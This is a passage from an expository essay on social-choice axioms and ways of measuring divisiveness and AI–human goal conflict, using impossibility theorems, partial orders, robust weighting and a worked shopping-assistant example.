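All three of Endriss's impossibility theorems involve position unanimity and require at least three proposals. One shows that position unanimity is incompatible with Pareto efficiency. Suppose half of a group ranks three proposals *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. Everyone prefers *a* to the other two, so Pareto efficiency allows only *a* to be selected. But *a* is first in every ranking, so position unanimity excludes it, and no proposal can be selected.

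Endriss suggests looking for a version of position unanimity that affects only proposals that Pareto efficiency can't rule out. Such an axiom would presumably need an exception for cases like this one, where *a* is the only such proposal.

### Making other proposals look divisive

An index of disagreement for a whole group might seem an easy way to find the most divisive proposal. We could move one proposal to the top of everyone's ranking, so that nobody disagrees about it, and see how far the index falls. The most divisive proposals would be those whose move lowers the index most. This method satisfies uniform reinforcement if the index is the average number of pairs of proposals that two people order differently. It also satisfies clone consistency when used with any index that treats all proposals alike.

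However, Endriss proves that the method violates position unanimity whenever the index treats all proposals alike. Suppose one person ranks three proposals *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Both put *b* in the middle, so position unanimity excludes it.

| Proposal moved to the top | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| *b* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b*, *c*, *a* |
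| *c* | *c*, *a*, *b* | *c*, *b*, *a* |

In every row, both people rank the same proposal first and the other two in opposite orders. The rows differ only in the names of the proposals, so the index has the same value in each, and the method must select all three proposals.

Endriss tentatively suggests that *b* adds to the disagreement without being divisive itself. It stands between *a* and *c* in both rankings, which pushes them further apart. An index for the whole group does not distinguish a divisive proposal from one that makes others look divisive. Counting pairs shows the same thing, since the two people order all three pairs of proposals differently and each proposal, including *b*, belongs to two of them.

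### Similar proposals and agreed positions

The same two rankings prove that no selection function satisfies anonymity, equal treatment of proposals, clone consistency and position unanimity together:

1. Swapping the names *a* and *c* has the same effect as swapping the two people. By anonymity and equal treatment of proposals, the selection must therefore include both *a* and *c* or neither.
2. Position unanimity excludes *b*. Since the selection cannot be empty, it must consist of *a* and *c*.
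3. But *a* and *b* are next to each other in both rankings, so they are clones, while *a* and *c* are not. Clone consistency therefore requires the selection to include *b* as well.

With Borda points, the measure of Navarrete and colleagues gives *a* and *c* a divisiveness of 2 and *b* a divisiveness of 0. It therefore excludes *b*, the proposal on whose position everyone agrees, but it treats clones differently. The method based on a whole-group index treats clones alike but does not exclude *b*.

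Endriss thinks the subject needs much more research, and he does not conclude that every attempt to measure divisiveness will fail. Position unanimity seems central to him. The four axioms would no longer contradict each other if this one were relaxed to let a function select a proposal whose position everyone agrees on, provided it also selects all the others. But the obvious function that then satisfies the axioms always selects every proposal, so it can't single out the divisive ones. He thinks weakening clone consistency is more promising. In his view, similar proposals should be treated similarly, but his axiom may express this too narrowly.

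The example supports him. Proposal *b* counts as a clone of both *a* and *c*, although the two people disagree sharply about how *a* compares with *c*. Being neighbours in a ranking of three proposals is weak evidence of similarity. It would be much stronger evidence in a ranking of 120, but two proposals would then rarely be neighbours in everyone's ranking. A more useful axiom would probably cover proposals that are close together in most rankings, and require them to be similarly divisive instead of requiring the selection to include both.

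### Ranked proposals and separate issues

These difficulties arise largely because proposals in a ranking compete for positions. Nobody can move one proposal down without moving another up. Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates*, found a related impossibility for rules that select the two proposals whose order causes the most conflict. They proved that no rule has all three of these properties:

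- It selects a pair that people order differently whenever there is one.
- If it selects a pair and someone then moves the two proposals further apart, it still selects that pair.
- It never selects a pair if another pair divides people into groups of the same sizes and is at least as far apart in matching rankings, and further apart in at least one.

Suppose two people rank four proposals *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*. They disagree only about the order of *a* and *b* and the order of *c* and *d*. Say the rule selects *a* and *b*. If the second person now moves *a* to the bottom, the conflict over *a* and *b* increases, because they are one place apart in one ranking and three places apart in the other. But the move also creates a larger conflict over *a* and *d*, which are now three and two places apart, in opposite orders, so the rule may no longer select *a* and *b*. The proof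 is nearly the same if the rule starts with *c* and *d*.

The pairwise conflict score avoids this problem because agents hold a separate goal on each issue, and raising a conflict value on one issue does not affect the others. The score is an average over issues, so the most divisive issue is the one with the highest individual score. In the shopping case of Kierans and colleagues, that is household goods, at 0.42 compared with 0.09 for food. Splitting household goods into two identical issues changes the overall score, but each half still scores 0.42.

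Close counterparts of Endriss's axioms can hold at the same time here. An issue without conflict scores 0, so it is never the most divisive if any other issue has a positive score. Identical issues get identical scores. A counterpart of uniform reinforcement holds when all stakes are 1 and every issue has the same number of mutually exclusive goals. New agents spread evenly over each issue's goals then add the same number of conflicts to every issue, so the ranking of issues does not change.

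Overlap-sensitive scores, which give extra weight to pairs of agents who conflict on several issues, bring back part of the difficulty. Suppose four agents with stakes of 1 face four issues, each with two mutually exclusive goals. On three issues, agent 1 opposes the other three agents, and on the fourth, agents 1 and 2 oppose agents 3 and 4. The fourth issue is the most divisive by itself, since four pairs conflict on it and only three conflict on each of the others. But if the score squares each pair's average conflict, settling the fourth issue lowers the score by 0.17, while settling any one of the others lowers it by 0.20. This may be a good reason to settle one of the others first, even though the fourth issue is still more divisive.

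Endriss's theorems are also relevant if a developer learns about people's goals only from rankings. Someone who ranks ten possible features of an assistant may put one in fifth place because they like it moderately, or because they strongly want the four above it. If people score each feature separately, one feature's score doesn't have to be lower because others are preferred, but the developer then has to know whether one person's score of 0.8 means the same as another's.

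## Reporting more than one number

Most conflicts between axioms arise when an analyst combines separate issues or agents into one total. An analyst who doesn't need a total can publish the separate results, or report only the comparisons that hold however the issues are combined.

### Worse on every issue

Suppose a retailer is considering four versions of a shopping assistant. The table gives the average conflict between the customers and each version.

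| Version | Privacy | Price | Delivery | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Version 2 has more conflict than version 1 on every issue, so it is worse however much each issue matters. The other five pairs are unranked because each version is better than the other on at least one issue. A ranking that can leave pairs undecided is called a partial order.

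Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, used partial orders to compare three algorithms for training neural networks. They measured performance and speed on eight tasks, and counted one algorithm as better on a task only if it was better by at least one measure and worse by neither. They then identified the most and least typical of the eight partial orders, rather than averaging them. The least typical came from a network that modelled the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two refinements of it. Such an exception can help a designer decide whether the task belongs in the test.

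If all agents have the same stake in any given issue, requiring a ranking to hold on every issue is equivalent to requiring it to hold for every possible set of stakes. The stakes then work as weights, and we can scale them to add up to 1 without changing the ranking. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one option is at least as good as another under every possible set of weights exactly when it is at least as good on every component. Being at least as good on every component is clearly sufficient, and putting all the weight on one component at a time shows that it is also necessary. If agents' stakes can differ, the same argument shows that the ranking holds for all stakes only if no pair of agents is in greater conflict on any issue in the situation ranked as less misaligned.

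Because these comparisons never add one issue to another, they don't need a common unit. We could stretch the privacy scale and compress the price scale, and version 2 would still be worse than version 1. But when there are many issues, few pairs of versions can be ranked this way. If conflict values were random and independent, two versions could be ranked a quarter of the time with three issues, but less than 1% of the time with eight.

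### Narrowing the set of stakes

Hardly anyone thinks delivery could be all that matters. If people can agree on a narrower range of weights, we can call one version worse when its weighted score is higher for every choice of weights in that range.

| Allowed weights | Ranked pairs (better version first) |
|---|---|
| Any | 1–2 |
| Each issue between 20% and 60% | 1–2, 1–4 |
| Privacy at least as important as price, price at least as important as delivery | 1–2, 1–3, 4–2 |
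| Each issue between 30% and 40% | All six, in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 |

An incomplete ranking can still narrow the choice. With weights between 20% and 60%, the retailer can discard versions 2 and 4 and only has to decide between 1 and 3.

According to Foster and colleagues, any partial order that satisfies four axioms must come from a set of weights in this way. The order must be consistent and continuous, it must respect improvements on every component, and it must compare two options the same way after each is mixed with a third in the same proportions. Anyone who accepts these axioms therefore only has to choose the set of weights.

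Foster and colleagues suggest starting from one preferred set of weights and letting a share ε of the total weight be divided among the issues in any way. With equal weights and ε = 0.4, each issue gets between 20% and 60%. The largest ε at which a comparison still holds measures how robust it is. If *A* is the difference between two options under the preferred weights, and *B* is the largest difference in the opposite direction under any weights, this value is *A*/(*A* + *B*). Version 1's advantage over version 4 has a robustness of 0.5, while version 3's advantage over version 4 has only 0.14. When Foster and colleagues applied the measure to the Human Development Index, many comparisons between countries held under all weights, but many of those among the top ten countries were fragile.

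The set of weights can also come from negotiation. Seth and McGillivray, who test whether countries' improvements on the same index are robust, assume a consensus on the minimum and maximum weight for each component. An agreed order of importance also helps. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) found that countries' rankings in AI development varied less when random weights had to follow a given order than when they were completely random.

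The choice of set gives companies a new way to manipulate the comparison. Widening the set never increases the number of pairs that can be ranked, so a company whose assistant compares badly with a competitor's could argue for a wider set by insisting that the importance of each issue is very uncertain.

### Mean, median and worst case

A table can also show who is in conflict. Suppose version 1 has ten customers, and all stakes are 1. On privacy, eight customers agree with the assistant, and the other two are in total conflict with the assistant and those eight. On price, the customers all want the same thing, and each has a conflict of 0.3 with the assistant. On delivery, five customers have a conflict of 0.2 with the assistant, the other five have a conflict of 0.6 with it, and the two groups have a conflict of 0.4 with each other.

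| Issue | Pairs | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Customer and assistant | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | Two customers | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Price | Customer and assistant | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Price | Two customers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | Customer and assistant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Delivery | Two customers | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The pairwise conflict score for all eleven agents is 0.21. Price contributes least to it, with an issue score of 0.05, yet it is the issue on which the retailer could remove all conflict by changing the assistant, because the customers already agree. On privacy, no single goal would suit everyone, so separate settings for each customer would probably help more. Privacy looks like the assistant's best issue by the mean and like no problem by the median, but in the worst case someone is in total conflict with the assistant over it.

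Tables soon become too large to read. Five groups give fifteen kinds of pair, including pairs within a group, so reporting three statistics for each kind of pair on each of eight issues takes 360 numbers.

### How agreement reacts to one dissenter

Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, define minimal, mean and median agreement for a group choosing which items to accept. An agent's satisfaction with a choice is the share of items on which the choice matches what the agent wanted. Minimal agreement is the highest minimum satisfaction across agents that any choice can achieve, and mean and median agreement are defined the same way using the mean and median.

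In the paper's example, three managers discuss three initiatives. One wants all three, one wants only the second and third, and one wants none. Accepting the second and third gives the managers satisfactions of 2/3, 1 and 1/3. No other choice gives a higher minimum, mean or median, so minimal agreement is 1/3 and mean and median agreement are both 2/3.

Kampik and Nieves observe that a single dissenter affects minimal agreement the most and median agreement the least. To see how large the difference is, suppose that some of ten managers want none of the three initiatives and the rest want all of them.

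| Managers who want none | Minimal agreement | Mean agreement | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1 |

One dissenter lowers minimal agreement as much as four do, and would lower it as much in a group of a thousand. Median agreement stays at 1 even if four out of ten managers oppose everything. Of the three measures, only the mean changes in both steps.

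These measures describe the best available compromise, while a misalignment score describes existing conflict. The best compromise may also differ from one measure to another. With one dissenter, a mean of 0.90 requires accepting all three initiatives, which leaves the dissenter with nothing, but a minimum of 0.33 requires rejecting at least one. A report that gives the three figures should name the choice behind each so that readers don't assume one decision achieves them all.

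Kampik and Nieves also remove a value, such as privacy, from the agents' priorities and recalculate agreement to measure how much that value contributes to disagreement. In one abstract example, removing a value raises minimal agreement from 0.50 to 0.75 and mean agreement from 0.75 to 0.92.

### How often a score satisfies an axiom

We can ask how often a rule satisfies an axiom, instead of whether it always does. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often rules for electing committees violate various axioms, using simulated and real preferences. The results varied greatly with the kind of preferences. Neural networks they trained to avoid violations could violate the axioms less often than traditional rules.

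Their method covers only axioms that can be checked from one set of votes and its result, which excludes monotonicity because it compares two sets of votes. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) tests monotonicity on real elections by moving the top-ranked candidate up in the rankings of a random 20% to 80% of voters and counting how often the new result violates the axiom.

*The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) gives a general framework for both kinds of axiom. The framework assigns a probability to each possible input and calculates how likely a rule is to satisfy each combination of axioms.

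We can apply this to the pairwise conflict score. Suppose two agents have mutually exclusive goals on a single issue, and each independently has a 10% chance of having a stake of 0. The table shows when the score satisfies one-sided sensitivity (a conflict counts if either agent has a stake) and null-issue invariance (undisputed issues don't affect the score).

| Stakes | Probability | One-sided sensitivity | Null-issue invariance |
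|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 0 | 0.81 | Holds | Fails |
| One is 0 | 0.18 | Fails | Holds |
| Both are 0 | 0.01 | Holds | Holds |

The score satisfies one-sided sensitivity with probability 0.82 and null-issue invariance with probability 0.19, but it satisfies both together with probability only 0.01. Even the 0.19 overstates the score's invariance, because null issues leave the score unchanged only when it is already 0.

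Bardier also divides the blame for incompatibility among the axioms. Whenever a rule violates any axioms, those axioms share the blame equally. Here, null-issue invariance gets 0.81 and one-sided sensitivity gets 0.18, which add up to the 0.99 probability that at least one fails. This division is the Shapley value from game theory, a standard way to divide a joint cost. Bardier proves that it is the only method with three properties: the shares add up to the total probability of failure, the axioms' names don't matter, and an axiom's share depends only on how much adding it to each combination of the others lowers the chance of satisfying them all. An axiom with a large share may still be reasonable, since the problem may be the score.

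To grade a rule overall, Bardier has the user assign a value to each combination of axioms. The grade is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the probability that the rule satisfies exactly the axioms in that combination.

All these figures depend on the assumed probabilities. If no agent ever had a stake of 0, one-sided sensitivity would always hold and null-issue invariance would always fail. Bardier discusses comparing rules under several probability distributions, which can again leave some pairs unranked. For misalignment, this seems unavoidable for now, because nobody knows which profiles of people and AI systems are typical.

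How often a score violates an axiom also doesn't measure how severe the violations are. The pairwise conflict score violates replication invariance as often in groups of 1,000 agents as in groups of 3, but copying every agent once lowers the score by 0.05% in the larger group and 20% in the smaller one.

### What indices of well-being have and have not solved

National statistics offices have faced similar choices for years. In their 2026 review, da Silva Vieira and colleagues list seven conditions for an index of sustainable and inclusive well-being, such as sensitivity to inequality and limits on how far success in one area can offset failure in another. No method they reviewed meets all seven. Fairness between generations is the least developed condition, since none of the methods combines present and future well-being. They also found that, for most of the conditions, the choice of what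 to measure and on what scale determines whether an index meets them, before any averaging begins.

They then ranked ten fictitious countries on five indicators with 17 methods. Thirteen of the other 16 methods gave rankings close to the arithmetic mean's, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. Two methods that derive weights from the data reached only about 0.55. Changing only the weights gave a correlation of 0.92, close to the 0.88 from switching from the mean to the minimum. One country with extremely poor environmental results ranked anywhere from first to tenth. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula, although ten invented countries cannot show how large these effects would be in real data.

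The four versions of the shopping assistant show the same pattern. Version 1 ranks first whether we use the mean, the maximum or a power mean that squares the conflicts. But if price has 60% of the weight and the other two issues have 20% each, version 3 ranks above version 1, because its weighted misalignment score is 0.28 and version 1's is 0.30.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend reporting the range of ranks that each country gets under defensible methods and weights. They advise using the simplest transparent formula when the ranges are narrow. When the ranges are wide, they advise publishing them, explaining the choice of formula and keeping the full table beside the headline number. In 2026, a United Nations expert group proposed a table of 31 indicators without combining them, but also recommended work on headline figures.

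### The case for one number

The retailer can release only one version as the default, and a partial order may not determine which. Treating unranked versions as interchangeable can also lead to a bad result. If any weights are allowed, version 3 is unranked against both version 1 and version 2. The retailer could therefore replace version 1 with version 3, and later version 3 with version 2, without making a change that the partial order ranks as worse. Yet the customers would end up with more conflict on every issue. A complete ranking prevents this. The retailer could also prevent it by checking each new version against all earlier ones, but would still need another way to choose among the versions this doesn't rule out.

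Tracking misalignment over time raises the same difficulty. If conflict over privacy rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while conflicts over price and delivery each fall by 0.1, a partial order that allows any weights gives no overall trend, although the mean rises from 0.30 to 0.33.

Publishing a table does not remove the need for weights either. A manager who reads the table and picks version 3 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that lower conflict over price and delivery outweighs higher conflict over privacy. Other people can criticise published weights and recalculate the score with their own, which they cannot do with a private judgement. This seems the best argument for a single number, but it also supports publishing the table, because people need its figures to recalculate the score.

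Kierans and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require new frontier AI models to reach certain alignment scores on chosen issues, using specified data about people's preferences. A regulator could do this by setting a separate limit for each issue, which gives a clear decision without a total. But separate limits and a limit on the mean can give opposite results. If conflict on each issue may not exceed 0.5, version 2 passes and version 4 fails because its conflict on price is too high. If the mean may not exceed 0.42, version 4 passes and version 2 fails. Separate limits make sense if a conflict above 0.5 on one issue does harm that improvements on other issues cannot make up for. Otherwise, a limit on the mean makes sense.
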